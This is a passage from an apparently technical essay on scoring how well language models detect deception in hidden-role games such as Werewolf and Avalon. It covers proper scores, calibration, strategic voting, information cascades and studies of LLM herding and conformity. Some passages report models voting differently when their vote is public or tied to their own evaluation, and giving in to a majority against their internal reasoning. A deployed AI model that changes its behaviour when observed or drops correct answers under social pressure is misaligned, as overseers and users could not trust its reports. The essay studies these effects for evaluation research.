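The reason is how each model rated B, one of the two werewolves. Model 1 assigned both werewolves a probability above 1/3, although it suspected D slightly more than either. Model 2 identified A but was almost sure that B was innocent, and this one answer accounts for about three quarters of its squared error. Two proper scores can disagree about whether a model has learned anything. Here, log loss penalizes the mistake so heavily that Model 2 scores worse than the uninformed villager, but it still does better than the villager on the Brier score.

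One reason to prefer log loss is that it heavily penalizes confident errors. An agent that protects people from deception would do serious harm by being nearly certain that a deceiver is honest. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average log loss, while each player can add at most 1 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score.

A fair comparison of the two models would also need many games, because reporting honest probabilities gives the best score on average but not in every game. Given what B had said, 5% may have been a sensible estimate that happened to turn out badly.

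### Comparing a score with a reference

A Brier score of 0.198 means little until one knows what a player with no insight would get. The usual correction is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's score / reference score)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that matches the reference has 0, and a model that does worse than the reference has a negative skill. Model 1 has a skill of 0.20 and Model 2 has 0.11 when the reference is the uninformed villager's Brier score of 0.222. Their skills are 0.18 and −0.13 under log loss.

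The reference score changes during the game, just as the chance rate does for votes, so researchers who pool several days have to average it in the same way. If two werewolves remain among the four players a villager can suspect, stating a probability of 1/2 for each player gives a Brier score of 0.25. If only one remains, stating 1/4 gives 0.19. A model that scores 0.20 therefore does better than the reference only in the first case.

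In WOLF, suspicion scores have Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29 (lower is better), measured against the speakers' own labels. The paper describes suspicion as predictive but underconfident, but listeners would have had better Brier scores if they had given the same answer for every statement. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and always answering 0.694, the overall share of deceptive statements, would score 0.21.

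An uninformed prior is also a weak baseline, because by the time players have heard every speech they have also seen the public events, some of which reveal roles without any lie detection. In *AVCORP*, for instance, a good player who goes on a two-person mission that fails knows that the other member is evil. This happened to the investigator in 85 of 250 games.

A stricter baseline is a program that uses the public events and ignores the conversation, as the most basic version of CSP4SDG does. From the perspective of an ordinary servant in Avalon, its marginal accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Adding the players' claims and suspicions raised it only to 0.60. Marginal accuracy is a flawed measure, but these figures suggest that most of the program's improvement over guessing came from missions and other events. A language model that improved on the uninformed prior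 by the same amount might have learned little from the conversation, where most of the lying takes place.

### Calibration and resolution

A model can get a poor Brier score because it cannot tell werewolves from villagers, or because it can but states the wrong probabilities. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate these two problems. The method groups together all the players who received the same stated probability and compares it with how often they turned out to be werewolves:

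Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual share of werewolves. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of werewolves and the overall share, *b*. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty equals *b*(1 − *b*).

Suppose a model rates six players on the first day of each of 100 games. In every game, it gives each of two players a 60% chance of being a werewolf and each of the other four a 20% chance, so the probabilities add up to two. Half of the 200 players rated at 60% are werewolves, as are a quarter of the 400 rated at 20%.

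The stated probabilities are off by 10 points in the smaller group and 5 points in the larger one, so the calibration error is 0.005. The groups' actual shares, 50% and 25%, lie on either side of the overall 33%, which gives a resolution of 0.014. Uncertainty is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. The Brier score is therefore 0.213, and the skill against the prior is 0.04.

The model can partly tell the players apart, but its probabilities are too far apart. If researchers replaced its 60% with 50% and its 20% with 25%, the calibration error would fall to zero and the skill would rise to about 0.06. This correction wouldn't teach the model anything new about lying, but researchers would need to work it out on one set of games and test it on another.

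Resolution is the component closest to skill at detecting deception. Calibration alone shows very little, since a villager who always states 1/3 on the first day is perfectly calibrated over many games without identifying anyone deceptive. But good resolution with poor calibration is risky for anyone who has to act on the stated probabilities, for example by excluding an agent once its probability of being deceptive passes 90%.

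Splitting the score into three terms requires a lot of data. Models state many different probabilities, so researchers have to group similar values, and the terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. When a group contains few answers, its share of werewolves varies by chance, which makes both calibration error and resolution look larger than they are. The six answers in a game are also related, so resampling whole games is a safer way to calculate margins of error, as it is for votes.

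### Probabilities that don't add up

The probabilities that language models state don't always add up to the number of hidden opponents, as the sample answer from Light and colleagues shows. Their prompt tells the model to put 0.5 when unsure. Doing so for every other player gives the right total in five-player Avalon, where two of a servant's four fellow players are evil, but in the seven-player Werewolf game it would imply three werewolves among the other six players.

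Suppose a game has two werewolves, and a model gives A an 80% chance of being one and each of the other five players 12%. These probabilities add up to 1.4 instead of 2. Multiplying them all by 2/1.4 would raise A to 114%, which is impossible. Adding 0.1 to each works here, and it lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whichever two players are the werewolves, so that part of the model's error came from the incorrect total rather than from whom it suspected.

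Researchers can score the answers as stated, which counts the arithmetic as part of the skill, or correct them first. Correcting seems better for measuring deception detection, but it can change the results, so reporting both scores is useful.

### What separate probabilities leave out

Even when the probabilities for individual players add up correctly, they can leave out a model's beliefs about pairs of players. With six players, there are 15 possible pairs of werewolves. One villager might believe that the werewolves are either A and B or C and D, with equal probability. Another might be sure that one werewolf is in the first pair and one is in the second, without knowing which players they are. Both would give A, B, C and D 50% each and E and F zero, and get a Brier score of 0.167.

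Their beliefs are very different, though. If the village votes out A, and A turns out to be a werewolf, the first villager knows that B is the other one, while the second wrongly concludes that B is innocent. To see this difference in advance, researchers would have to ask for the probability of each of the 15 pairs. The second villager would give the true pair 0%. The first would give it 50%, for a log loss of 0.69, compared with 2.71 for someone who gave every pair 1/15.

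Xu and colleagues ask for the best assignment, which takes less work but recovers only part of this information. They score it by the share of players whose role it gets right, a measure that can be fragile. In 44 Mafia games between humans, CSP4SDG got 90% of roles right using public information alone but, oddly, only 76% when it also used what the players said.

The basic version uses only the fact that the people killed at night were innocent, so all role assignments that fit this fact are equally likely, and the program must pick one. A random pick would be right about 70% of the time, the same as the marginal accuracy. The extra 20 points probably come from the order in which the program lists tied assignments, not from better reasoning.

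### Stated zeros

If a model assigns zero probability to a player being a werewolf, and the player is one, the log loss is infinite. One such answer makes the average infinite too. Rounding makes such answers more likely. Light and colleagues ask for probabilities to two decimal places, so a model that follows the instruction has to report 0.004 as zero.

Researchers usually replace a probability of zero with a small number, called a floor, before computing the log score. The penalty for giving the true role a probability of zero is then 4.6 with a floor of 1% and 6.9 with a floor of 0.1%. Over 60 answers, one such mistake would add 0.08 or 0.12 to the average, respectively. Differences between models can easily be that small, so researchers should choose the floor before they see the results. The Brier score doesn't need a floor, because its penalty for the same mistake is exactly 1.

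### Roles that the player already knows

A score for deception detection should leave out every player whose role the model already knows. Suppose that by the second day two innocent players have left the game, their roles are public, and both werewolves are among the four players a villager can still suspect. An uninformed villager gives each of the four a 1/2 probability of being a werewolf, for a Brier score of 0.25. Including the two players who left, to whom the villager correctly assigns zero, lowers the score to 0.167. The villager then appears to have improved since the first day, when giving each of the six players a probability of 1/3 scored 0.222, despite having detected nothing.

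Counting the model's own role also inflates its accuracy. In CSP4SDG's six-player Avalon games, a servant who guesses at random has a marginal accuracy of 0.33, and half of that comes from knowing its own role. The assassin, an evil player who also knows its partner, reaches 0.58 by guessing. In Mafia, where the only roles are mafia and bystander, the mafia players know every player's role and should score 1.

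Five language models, from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V3, fell far short of these figures, scoring between 0.13 and 0.17 when given a servant's view of the game. A model would score 0.17 if it was certain of its own role and assigned zero probability to every other player's true role. So most of the five failed to use even the one role they knew, unless the software lost some of their answers. Their low scores are weak evidence of how well they detect lies.

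Pooling both sides raises the skill score for a similar reason. On the first day of the seven-player game, five majority-side players with no private information would each have a Brier score of 0.222. The two werewolves know who everyone is and would score zero. The average over all seven is 0.159, a skill of 0.29 against the prior, even though nobody has detected anything. The seer's private check also raises the skill score, but by less.

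Poor memory can also lower a pooled score. In the Mafia games, a language model given the mafia's view and the whole conversation assigned the true roles an average probability of only 0.59, although it had been told all of them.

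## When does it make sense to vote against one's own top suspect?

A player votes sincerely when they vote for their top suspect, and strategically when they vote for someone else because that serves their goal better. A villager wants their side to win, and their vote can help by changing who leaves the game or by giving the other players information. How much it helps depends partly on what everyone else does, so a villager's best vote isn't always for their top suspect.

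### When the top suspect is out of reach

In the earlier comparison of two models, Model 1 gave D a 50% chance of being a werewolf, A 45%, B 40%, C 30%, E 20% and F 15%. Suppose it can predict exactly how the other six players will vote: two for B, two for C, one for A and one for E. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw breaks ties. Suppose also that these votes don't change Model 1's probabilities.

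The value of a vote is then the chance that it leads to the removal of a werewolf. This equals each player's chance of leaving multiplied by the probability that the player is a werewolf, summed over all players. For example, if Model 1 votes for D, B and C remain tied on two votes each, so the value is (0.40 + 0.30)/2, or 0.35.

| Model 1 votes for | Who leaves | Chance of removing a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
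| A | A, B or C, at random | 0.38 |
| B | B | 0.40 |
| C | C | 0.30 |
| D (top suspect) | B or C, at random | 0.35 |
| E | B, C or E, at random | 0.30 |
| F | B or C, at random | 0.35 |

The best vote is for B, who is a werewolf. This vote counts as correct in vote accuracy even though Model 1's top suspect, D, is innocent. It mainly reflects good coordination, although in the log it looks as if Model 1 identified a werewolf.

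Players often vote at the same time and have to guess what the others will do. A player choosing a vote needs to consider only the cases in which it would change the result. Suppose Model 1 thinks there is an even chance that four of the others will vote for C instead. Model 1's vote couldn't save C in that case, so B is still the best vote.

If the result is already settled, a sincere vote doesn't change who leaves. A lone vote for D might persuade others to look at D more closely the next day. But if D is a werewolf, it might also get the voter killed that night.

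### Majority rules and abstentions

The best vote also depends on the voting rule. Some games use plurality, where the player with the most votes leaves, and others require a strict majority of the living players, which is four votes when seven are alive. In the example above, nobody could reach four, so Model 1 could vote for D without affecting the result.

Now suppose that three of the others vote for B, two for C and one for A. Under plurality, B leaves unless Model 1 votes for C, which would create a tie. Under a strict-majority rule, B leaves only if Model 1 also votes for B. Any other vote means that nobody leaves, so a vote for D could be a sincere accusation or a way of protecting B.

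Preventing an elimination can make sense when a mistake would badly hurt the village. Suppose four players are left in the seven-player game, one of them a werewolf, and the doctor is dead. If the village votes out an innocent player, the werewolf kills another that night and wins, because only one opponent remains. If the village votes nobody out, the werewolf still kills someone, but three players remain and the village gets another vote. A random elimination would remove the werewolf one time in four if held now, and one time in three if held the next day.

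A villager whose top suspect is only 40% likely to be the werewolf has a good reason to abstain, because if it survives the night, it will have only two suspects left, and one of them must be at least 50% likely to be the werewolf. Under plurality voting, though, one abstention achieves little unless others abstain too. Vote accuracy either excludes the abstention or counts it as an error, depending on how researchers treat abstentions.

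### What a tied vote implies

In a theory developed for juries, unlike in the discussion so far, the other voters' choices carry evidence, and a voter can learn something from the fact that its own vote would decide the outcome.

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assume that everyone votes sincerely, but Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this can be irrational even when all voters want the same thing. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing its vote while the others kept theirs.

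*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a community that votes on a restrictive COVID-19 policy. Everyone wants to accept the policy if the risk is high and reject it if the risk is low. Each voter privately receives a signal about the risk. If the risk is high, 90% of the signals are "high", but 60% are "high" even if the risk is low.

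Suppose there are three voters and both risk levels are equally likely beforehand. A voter with a "high" signal who had to decide alone would put the chance of high risk at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and accept the policy. But this voter's choice matters only if the other two split, and if they vote according to their signals, one of them must have received a "low" signal. "Low" signals are much more common when the risk is low. A split has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, if the risk is high and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, if it is low. Combining the split with the voter's own signal gives

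(0.18 × 0.9) / (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.6) = 0.36

The voter should reject the policy despite thinking the risk is probably high, because the risk is probably low in the only case where the vote counts.

A rule that requires a unanimous verdict makes the effect much stronger. For example, each of twelve jurors might privately receive a piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, with guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand. One juror's evidence suggests innocence, but that juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven all follow their own evidence, the odds of guilt in that case are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict too.

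But if every juror reasons this way, votes to convict are no longer good evidence of guilt. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found that the unanimity rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant than a smaller one.

In a hidden-role game, a villager who is about to break a tie should likewise ask what the tie says about the suspects. If B and C have two votes each, it matters who cast those votes and how the werewolves would be expected to vote. The villager may end up voting against the player it suspected most before considering the tie. Researchers who asked for its beliefs before the vote would then record a mismatch, although the vote follows from those beliefs and some further reasoning. (Copying the others without such a reason is a different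 matter.)

Discussion weakens the argument, because players who have already shared their evidence learn less from a tie. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds features such as communication to the jury model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. But according to Han and colleagues, communication is known to help in this way when voters have similar preferences, whereas in Werewolf some of the speakers want the village to vote wrongly.

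Han and colleagues study another remedy, a public straw poll followed by a binding vote. Voters who care about the true state follow their own signals in the poll, then vote for the option that looks best given the poll's result. In large groups, these strategies are close to an equilibrium even if some voters always want the same option, as werewolves would. This holds as long as neither option has more than half the group committed to it. The result is for two options, not six suspects, but it suggests that a final vote after a straw poll may reflect beliefs better than a single vote does.

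### Votes that protect a secret

A seer that has found a werewolf may vote for someone else to keep its own role hidden. Suppose it has checked A, whom nobody else suspects. A lone vote for A wouldn't remove A, but it might lead the werewolves to guess who the seer is and kill it. If the seer instead joins the others in voting for C, a villager, it can check another player and reveal both results later. Its vote counts as a miss even though it is certain that A is a werewolf.

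It is unclear whether language models vote this way, but their goals affect how much they reveal in speech. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed the goal of one player in eight-player games of Werewolf, running 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. Across four models, seers that wanted their team to win revealed their role in 36% of their utterances, while seers told to care only about staying alive did so in 20%. The self-interested seers also reported less often whom they had checked, so the village got less of its best information. Self-interested players did not survive significantly more often, and having one on the village side lowered the village's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average.

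Werewolves may vote against a partner to look innocent, especially if the partner is going to be voted out anyway. Their votes don't count toward vote accuracy, but they can lower it indirectly by misleading villagers who assume that a werewolf would never vote for another. In Mittal (2026), *Triadic Werewolf*, the prompt told werewolves never to vote out a teammate unless they needed to in order to maintain their cover. They still voted for a partner on the first ballot of the first day in 11 of 60 games. Some of these votes may have been tactical and others mistakes.

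In Avalon, a player's vote on a team doesn't necessarily show whether they trust its members. In a five-player game, suppose an ordinary good player has no evidence and isn't on the proposed two-person team. Two of the other four players are evil, so the chance that both team members are good is only 1/6. The player may still approve the team if the next proposal is unlikely to be better, or if a rejection would be the fifth in a row, which would give evil the win under the standard rules.

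Merlin has another reason to approve a bad team, because a player who rejects every team with an evil member is easy to identify as Merlin.

### A player who wants to be voted out

Mittal added a role called the Jester to Werewolf, which makes it dangerous to vote for the most suspicious player. The Jester belongs to neither side and wins only if the players vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. It therefore tries to look like a werewolf.

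The games have ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester. There is no seer, because its checks would give the village reliable information. After the debate, players vote and publicly give their reasons. Those who received votes defend themselves, then everyone votes again, and a player is eliminated only by a strict majority in this final vote. Mittal ran 60 games with three models, with a single model playing every role in each game. In half the games, the Jester could read lessons that the model had written after earlier games.

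The table shows the number of games, out of ten, in which the players voted out the Jester, and the number in which at least one werewolf voted for the Jester on the first day. Each cell gives the result without the lessons, then with them.

| Model | Jester voted out | Werewolf voted for Jester, first ballot | Werewolf voted for Jester, final ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
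| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 / 6 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 4 |

The players voted out the Jester in 33 of the 60 games. Ten games per cell are too few to compare the models closely, since the 95% interval for seven wins in ten runs from 40% to 89%. The paper's breakdown of how the games ended also implies five Jester wins for Llama with the lessons, not six. With the lessons, Llama's werewolves voted for the Jester less often on the first ballot but more often on the final one, so studies of games with a second vote need to state which ballot they count.

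A villager in this game should cast the vote that gives the village the best chance of winning, which may not be a vote for the most likely werewolf. Suppose a villager thinks that A has a 50% chance of being a werewolf, a 40% chance of being the Jester and a 10% chance of being innocent. For B, the chances are 35% werewolf, 5% Jester and 60% innocent. Suppose also that the village goes on to win 70% of games after removing a werewolf and 30% after removing an innocent player, and loses at once if it removes the Jester. Removing A gives the village a 38% chance of winning, and removing B gives it 42.5%. The villager should therefore try to remove B, even though A is the top suspect.

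A vote for the Jester counts as wrong, but the voter may have been right that the Jester was lying. The Jester labelled between 82% and 100% of its own statements as deceptive, depending on the model and condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, other players' average suspicion was roughly 0.65 to 0.81 for both the Jester and the werewolves, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and doctors. The players could largely tell deceivers from honest players, but they could not tell the Jester from the werewolves.

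Failing to tell the Jester from the werewolves would be enough to lose most games. If a village identifies the two werewolves and the Jester as the three deceivers but votes them out in random order, it removes both werewolves before the Jester only one time in three, ignoring deaths at night. In a further set of games with GPT-4.1, with roles reassigned between games, the villagers won 35%. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, they won all 11 games. The drop in wins therefore doesn't show that the villagers had become worse at noticing lies.

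The werewolves' votes for the Jester are harder to excuse. They know each other, so a very suspicious player who isn't a werewolf is quite likely to be the Jester. Their prompt also included a warning that they would lose if the Jester was voted out and advice not to vote for anyone "too suspicious". GPT-4.1's werewolves still voted for the Jester in most games. Since they already knew who the werewolves were, their mistake was strategic.

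Mittal also ranked each voter's choice among the players that voter found suspicious, with 1 as the most suspicious. The average rank was 1.9 in games the Jester won and 2.8 in the rest. GPT-4.1's voters stayed closest to their own top suspects, and its werewolves voted for the Jester most often. As in WOLF, the suspicion scores aren't role probabilities, but these results fit the idea that the models relied on suspicion without accounting for each suspect's goal.

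### Can the models vote strategically?

One might object that strategic voting doesn't happen in practice, because models that fall for the Jester are too weak to plan their votes. Votes would then be either sincere or mistaken, and researchers could treat them as noisy evidence of belief.

There is little direct evidence. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a suitable test in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* but report no results from language models. They also found no peer-reviewed measurements of this exact task. Their test gives a model its preferences among three to five options, the ballots of four other voters and the voting rule. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and checks whether any would give it a better result than a sincere one. Half of the 600 elections offer such an opportunity.

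The test separates insincere ballots that improved the result from those that failed to when a better result was possible, and from those that had no chance of helping. Random ballots produced a better result in 22% of the elections where one was available. Where none was available, 93% of random ballots still differed from the sincere one. A vote against the top suspect is therefore not enough to show that a model is voting strategically, because random voting often produces such votes.

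Han and colleagues come closer to observing models' reasons. They had 40 copies of GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 vote on whether to hire a job candidate and briefly explain each vote. Most voters wanted to hire only a qualified candidate. Each voter received a good or bad impression of the candidate. In one version, the chance of a good impression was 80% if the candidate was qualified and 60% if not. Voters who simply followed their impressions would therefore usually hire the candidate, qualified or not, and be right only about half the time.

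With a single vote, both models chose correctly in 50–56% of trials, with no sign that they reasoned from the possibility of a tie. With a straw poll first, DeepSeek R1 rose to 78–88%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 50%. Voters who switched after the poll usually explained that many others had disagreed with them. This shows that a model can learn from other voters' votes, but a voter who changes its mind and votes accordingly is still voting sincerely.

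Strategies written by two models give clearer signs of tactical voting in hidden-role games. One lesson that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote for its Jester was to vote for someone other than the main suspect "to appear wolf-like". About 44% of its 52 lessons mentioned voting or the group's consensus. GPT-5-mini also recommended test votes in its SocialGym guide. Both models could describe a vote that wasn't meant to name the most likely werewolf, although a written tactic doesn't prove that a particular vote followed it.

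The objection has some force for the models in these studies, which may often be making a mistake when they vote for someone other than their top suspect. But it is a poor basis for interpreting the votes of stronger models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and a model that reasons better should find more opportunities to vote strategically.

Researchers could look for such votes by adapting Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' method. Just before the vote, they would ask a model how likely each player is to be a werewolf and how it expects the others to vote. They could then calculate the value of every possible vote, as in the example with Model 1. A vote for B would have a higher value than a sincere vote for D. A vote for C would have a lower value than the sincere vote, so it would need another explanation, such as a wish to hide a role or go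 along with the group.

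## How far do language models follow the group when they vote?

When a villager joins three others in voting for C, it may suspect C more than before because the others might have good reasons for their votes. Or it may still suspect A and vote for C only to avoid standing out. Both are bandwagoning, and the log shows the same vote in either case.

Social psychologists speak of informational conformity when people treat others' choices as evidence, and of normative conformity when they go along to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Informational conformity changes the villager's role beliefs, and its vote changes with them. Normative conformity changes only the vote. (Joining a bloc to break a tie is a tactical choice and requires neither.)

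Asking players privately about their beliefs after the vote would reveal the villager that still suspects A. It wouldn't show whether a villager that suspects C reached that conclusion itself or took it from other players' votes.

### How a cascade forms

Copying can make sense for each voter and still be bad for the group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain why in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

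Suppose five villagers have narrowed their search to A and C, exactly one of whom is a werewolf. Both are equally likely before the villagers consider any clues or votes. The villagers vote aloud, one after another. Each has a private clue that points to the werewolf with probability 2/3, independently of the others' clues. Each votes for the likelier suspect and follows its own clue if the evidence is tied.

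The first villager has only its own clue to go on. If the second villager's clue agrees with the first vote, the second villager votes the same way. If the clue disagrees, the evidence is tied and the second villager follows its own clue. In both cases, its vote reveals its clue.

Suppose the first two villagers vote for C, but the third villager's clue points to A. The third villager can infer that two clues point to C and one to A. Each clue doubles the odds in the direction it points, so the odds that C is the werewolf are 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, and the third villager should vote for C. It would have voted the same way if its own clue had pointed to C, so the others learn nothing new from its vote. The fourth and fifth villagers are therefore in the same position as the third, and they vote for C too.

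The first two villagers are both right with a probability of 4/9, both wrong with a probability of 1/9, and split with a probability of 4/9. After a split, the third villager follows its own clue. It is therefore right with a probability of

4/9 + 4/9 × 2/3 = 20/27

or 74%. In the rounds where the first two agree, copying them is right 80% of the time. The table compares this open vote with a secret ballot in which everyone follows their own clue.

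| | Votes in turn | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| First and second voters right | 67% | 67% |
| Third and fourth voters right | 74% | 67% |
| Fifth voter right | 77% | 67% |
| Vote accuracy, all five voters | 72% | 67% |
| Majority of the five right | 77% | 79% |
| All five wrong | 11% | 0.4% |

Vote accuracy is higher when the villagers vote in turn, although none of them has become better at detecting deception. The group's decision is slightly worse, because villagers who copy earlier votes add no new clues. In one round in nine, the first two villagers vote wrongly and all the others copy them.

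The votes in a round are also no longer independent. In this example, five votes cast in turn give less information about a model's accuracy than two independent votes would.

Belief-vote consistency doesn't reveal the copying, because the third villager thinks C is the more likely werewolf by the time it votes. Researchers would have to ask for its belief before the first vote to find out that its own clue pointed to A.

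Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with people in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Participants privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then took turns publicly guessing which urn it came from, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the earlier guesses gave people good reason to copy them.

### When some of the voters are werewolves

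In the cascade above, all the voters want to find the werewolf. Some voters in a hidden-role game don't, which can remove the reason to copy other votes.

An ordinary villager in the seven-player game may know that exactly one of A and C is a werewolf. The other werewolf must then be one of the remaining four players. If that werewolf always votes for the innocent suspect, and the other three players follow clues that are right 2/3 of the time, then from the villager's point of view a vote by any one of the four has a 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 chance of being correct, the same as a coin toss.

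Two matching votes don't help a villager either. The hidden werewolf has an even chance of being one of the two voters, and then they can agree only on the innocent suspect. The probability that both voters name the werewolf is 1/2 × 4/9, or 2/9. The probability that both name the innocent suspect is 1/2 × 1/9 + 1/2 × 1/3, which is also 2/9. A villager who copies them is therefore right half the time, less often than the two thirds it would get by following its own clue. Three matching votes would be slight evidence that the player voted for is innocent.

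The example is simpler than a real game, in which werewolves don't always vote to protect a partner and speeches give players more than a single clue. But it shows how a habit of following others could help a model in a team and still make it easy to fool in a hidden-role game. Experiments in which all agents are on the same side therefore can't show how well a model will do in Werewolf.

### What models do when they can see others' votes

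In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models answered graduate-level science questions together. Each model could propose an answer or vote for one already proposed, and the group chose an answer by majority. The models had no hidden roles, and all of them were trying to find the correct answer.

In the standard version, where the models couldn't see one another's votes, the first answer to receive a vote won on 54.1% of questions. When the models could see who had voted for what, and why, it won on 67.8%. A good answer tends to attract both early and late votes even if nobody copies, so the increase of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of how much the models followed one another than the 67.8%.

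In some logs, the models mention the majority directly. One favoured an answer "since it has the majority of votes". The models also saw the reasons for each vote, so arguments may have persuaded some of them. They did not always follow the group. In the standard version, GPT-5 cast 81% of its votes for its own answer.

He and colleagues found a larger effect in Survivor and Dead Last, two SocialGym games in which six players talk and vote one another out until three are left. After one player publicly called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with the 24% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive caller, with 74% of the others' votes going to the player it named in its first call.

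Neither game has hidden roles, so there is no correct player to vote for. Players also have a good reason to vote together, since a lone vote rarely removes anyone and Dead Last requires a strict majority. Following a call may be a sign of skill in these games, because strong models tended to drop their own call and join someone else's when theirs lost support, while weak models often voted for players nobody had named.

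The same study suggests that calls may work differently in Werewolf. When the werewolves used GPT-5-mini's guide to the game, both of them called for test votes on the first day in 95% of games. The villagers, who were also GPT-5-mini but had no guide, cast 82% of their votes for the werewolves, compared with 68% in ordinary games. The calls seem to have drawn suspicion to the callers. This is one model reacting to one unusual tactic, but it is a reason not to assume that the 65% from Survivor and Dead Last applies to hidden-role games.

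The copied accusations in Insider suggest that weaker models may be less discerning in hidden-role games. In Resistance, where players vote on a leader's proposed team, Qwen3-32B approved 97% of teams that included a spy and 99% of those that didn't. GPT-5-mini approved 73% and 96%, respectively. The votes alone don't show whether Qwen3-32B trusted nearly every leader or tended to say yes regardless.

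### Cascades that don't correct themselves

A cascade can end if later voters have strong enough evidence of their own. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in large groups of models. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked.

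Each agent in the new experiment saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one group of 1,440 agents who knew nothing about the others' choices. They also ran 16 groups of 720 agents who acted in turn and could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

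The visible counts pulled the choices of all 13 models away from what the independent agents had recommended. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among the independent agents did, for all 13 models. In the human experiment, later choices moved closer to independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' later choices did not do so consistently.

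The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs and could choose how many to try. The task also had no hidden roles or correct answers. Still, the results suggest that a wrong start can be hard to undo when many copies of one model choose in turn.

The results also suggest that stronger models may be less prone to herding. When the list was sorted by popularity, models with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less from independent choices (rank correlation −0.85), and GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did. The tested models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older or smaller ones, so the leading models of late 2026 may herd less on a task like this. But stronger models might also be better at reading other voters, and follow them more when there is good reason to.

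### When models change their answers

Other researchers control what the group says. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had a model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, answer multiple-choice questions. They then showed it another agent's answer, which they had chosen, and let it answer again.

When the other agent gave the answer that the model had ranked second most likely, the model changed its own answer on 48% of questions, averaged over six question sets. This fell to 29% when the other agent gave the answer that the model had ranked least likely. The model also changed its answer more often when it had been unsure of its first one. Both patterns suggest that the model weighed the new answer against its own view, as informational conformity would require. But 29% is high for an answer that the model had ranked last and that came with no supporting reasons.

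In groups of five agents, the flip rate on difficult academic questions varied from 36% to 63%, depending on how Cho and colleagues presented the other answers. It was highest when they put the dissenting answers first, added reasons and described the other agents as having graduate degrees. Telling the agents to be agreeable or stubborn did not change the rate on these questions.

Agents did not answer worse when they followed the group more. All five agents agreed on the correct answer for 29% of questions in the version with the most flips and 16% in the version with the fewest. The reasons probably helped, much as the straw poll helped DeepSeek R1 in Han and colleagues' hiring experiment.

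These experiments show how often models change their answers, but not whether they do so because someone is watching. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested this with a question that has no correct answer. They told a model that it was at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that a few participants preferred the other.

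The model's vote was either shown to everyone next to its name or cast anonymously. The others' preferences were the same in both versions, so any difference should come from whether the vote was public. Four of the six models conformed more when it was. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to voting publicly, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation of its performance.

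Bito and colleagues also tested informational conformity by telling the models that the other participants had already seen the room's wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models conformed more than they did in the ordinary anonymous vote. Most of the models therefore responded both to better information and to being observed.

The fruit experiment is more artificial than a game of Werewolf. Its prompt gave the models their preference and spelled out the social pressure, whereas a Werewolf player forms its own suspicions and isn't told about the pressure. Voting publicly in Werewolf is also risky, because werewolves can kill a player who accuses them. The experiment shows that making a vote public can by itself change how a model votes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hidden-role games.

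### What remains after a model gives in

If a model drops a correct answer for the majority's, its original reasoning may still be present inside it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of that reasoning in four open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect.

For example, a model first completes the statement "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is ...". To answer "Madrid", it needs to identify the country as Spain, which nobody mentions. Three scripted agents then all answer "Rome", and the model answers again. Just before it does, the researchers use a method called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into a ranking of words that it is close to producing. They check whether "Spain" is among the top 100 and compare it with an unrelated country. (The models rarely gave in on questions about capitals. They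 did so mainly on questions about where people were born or studied.)

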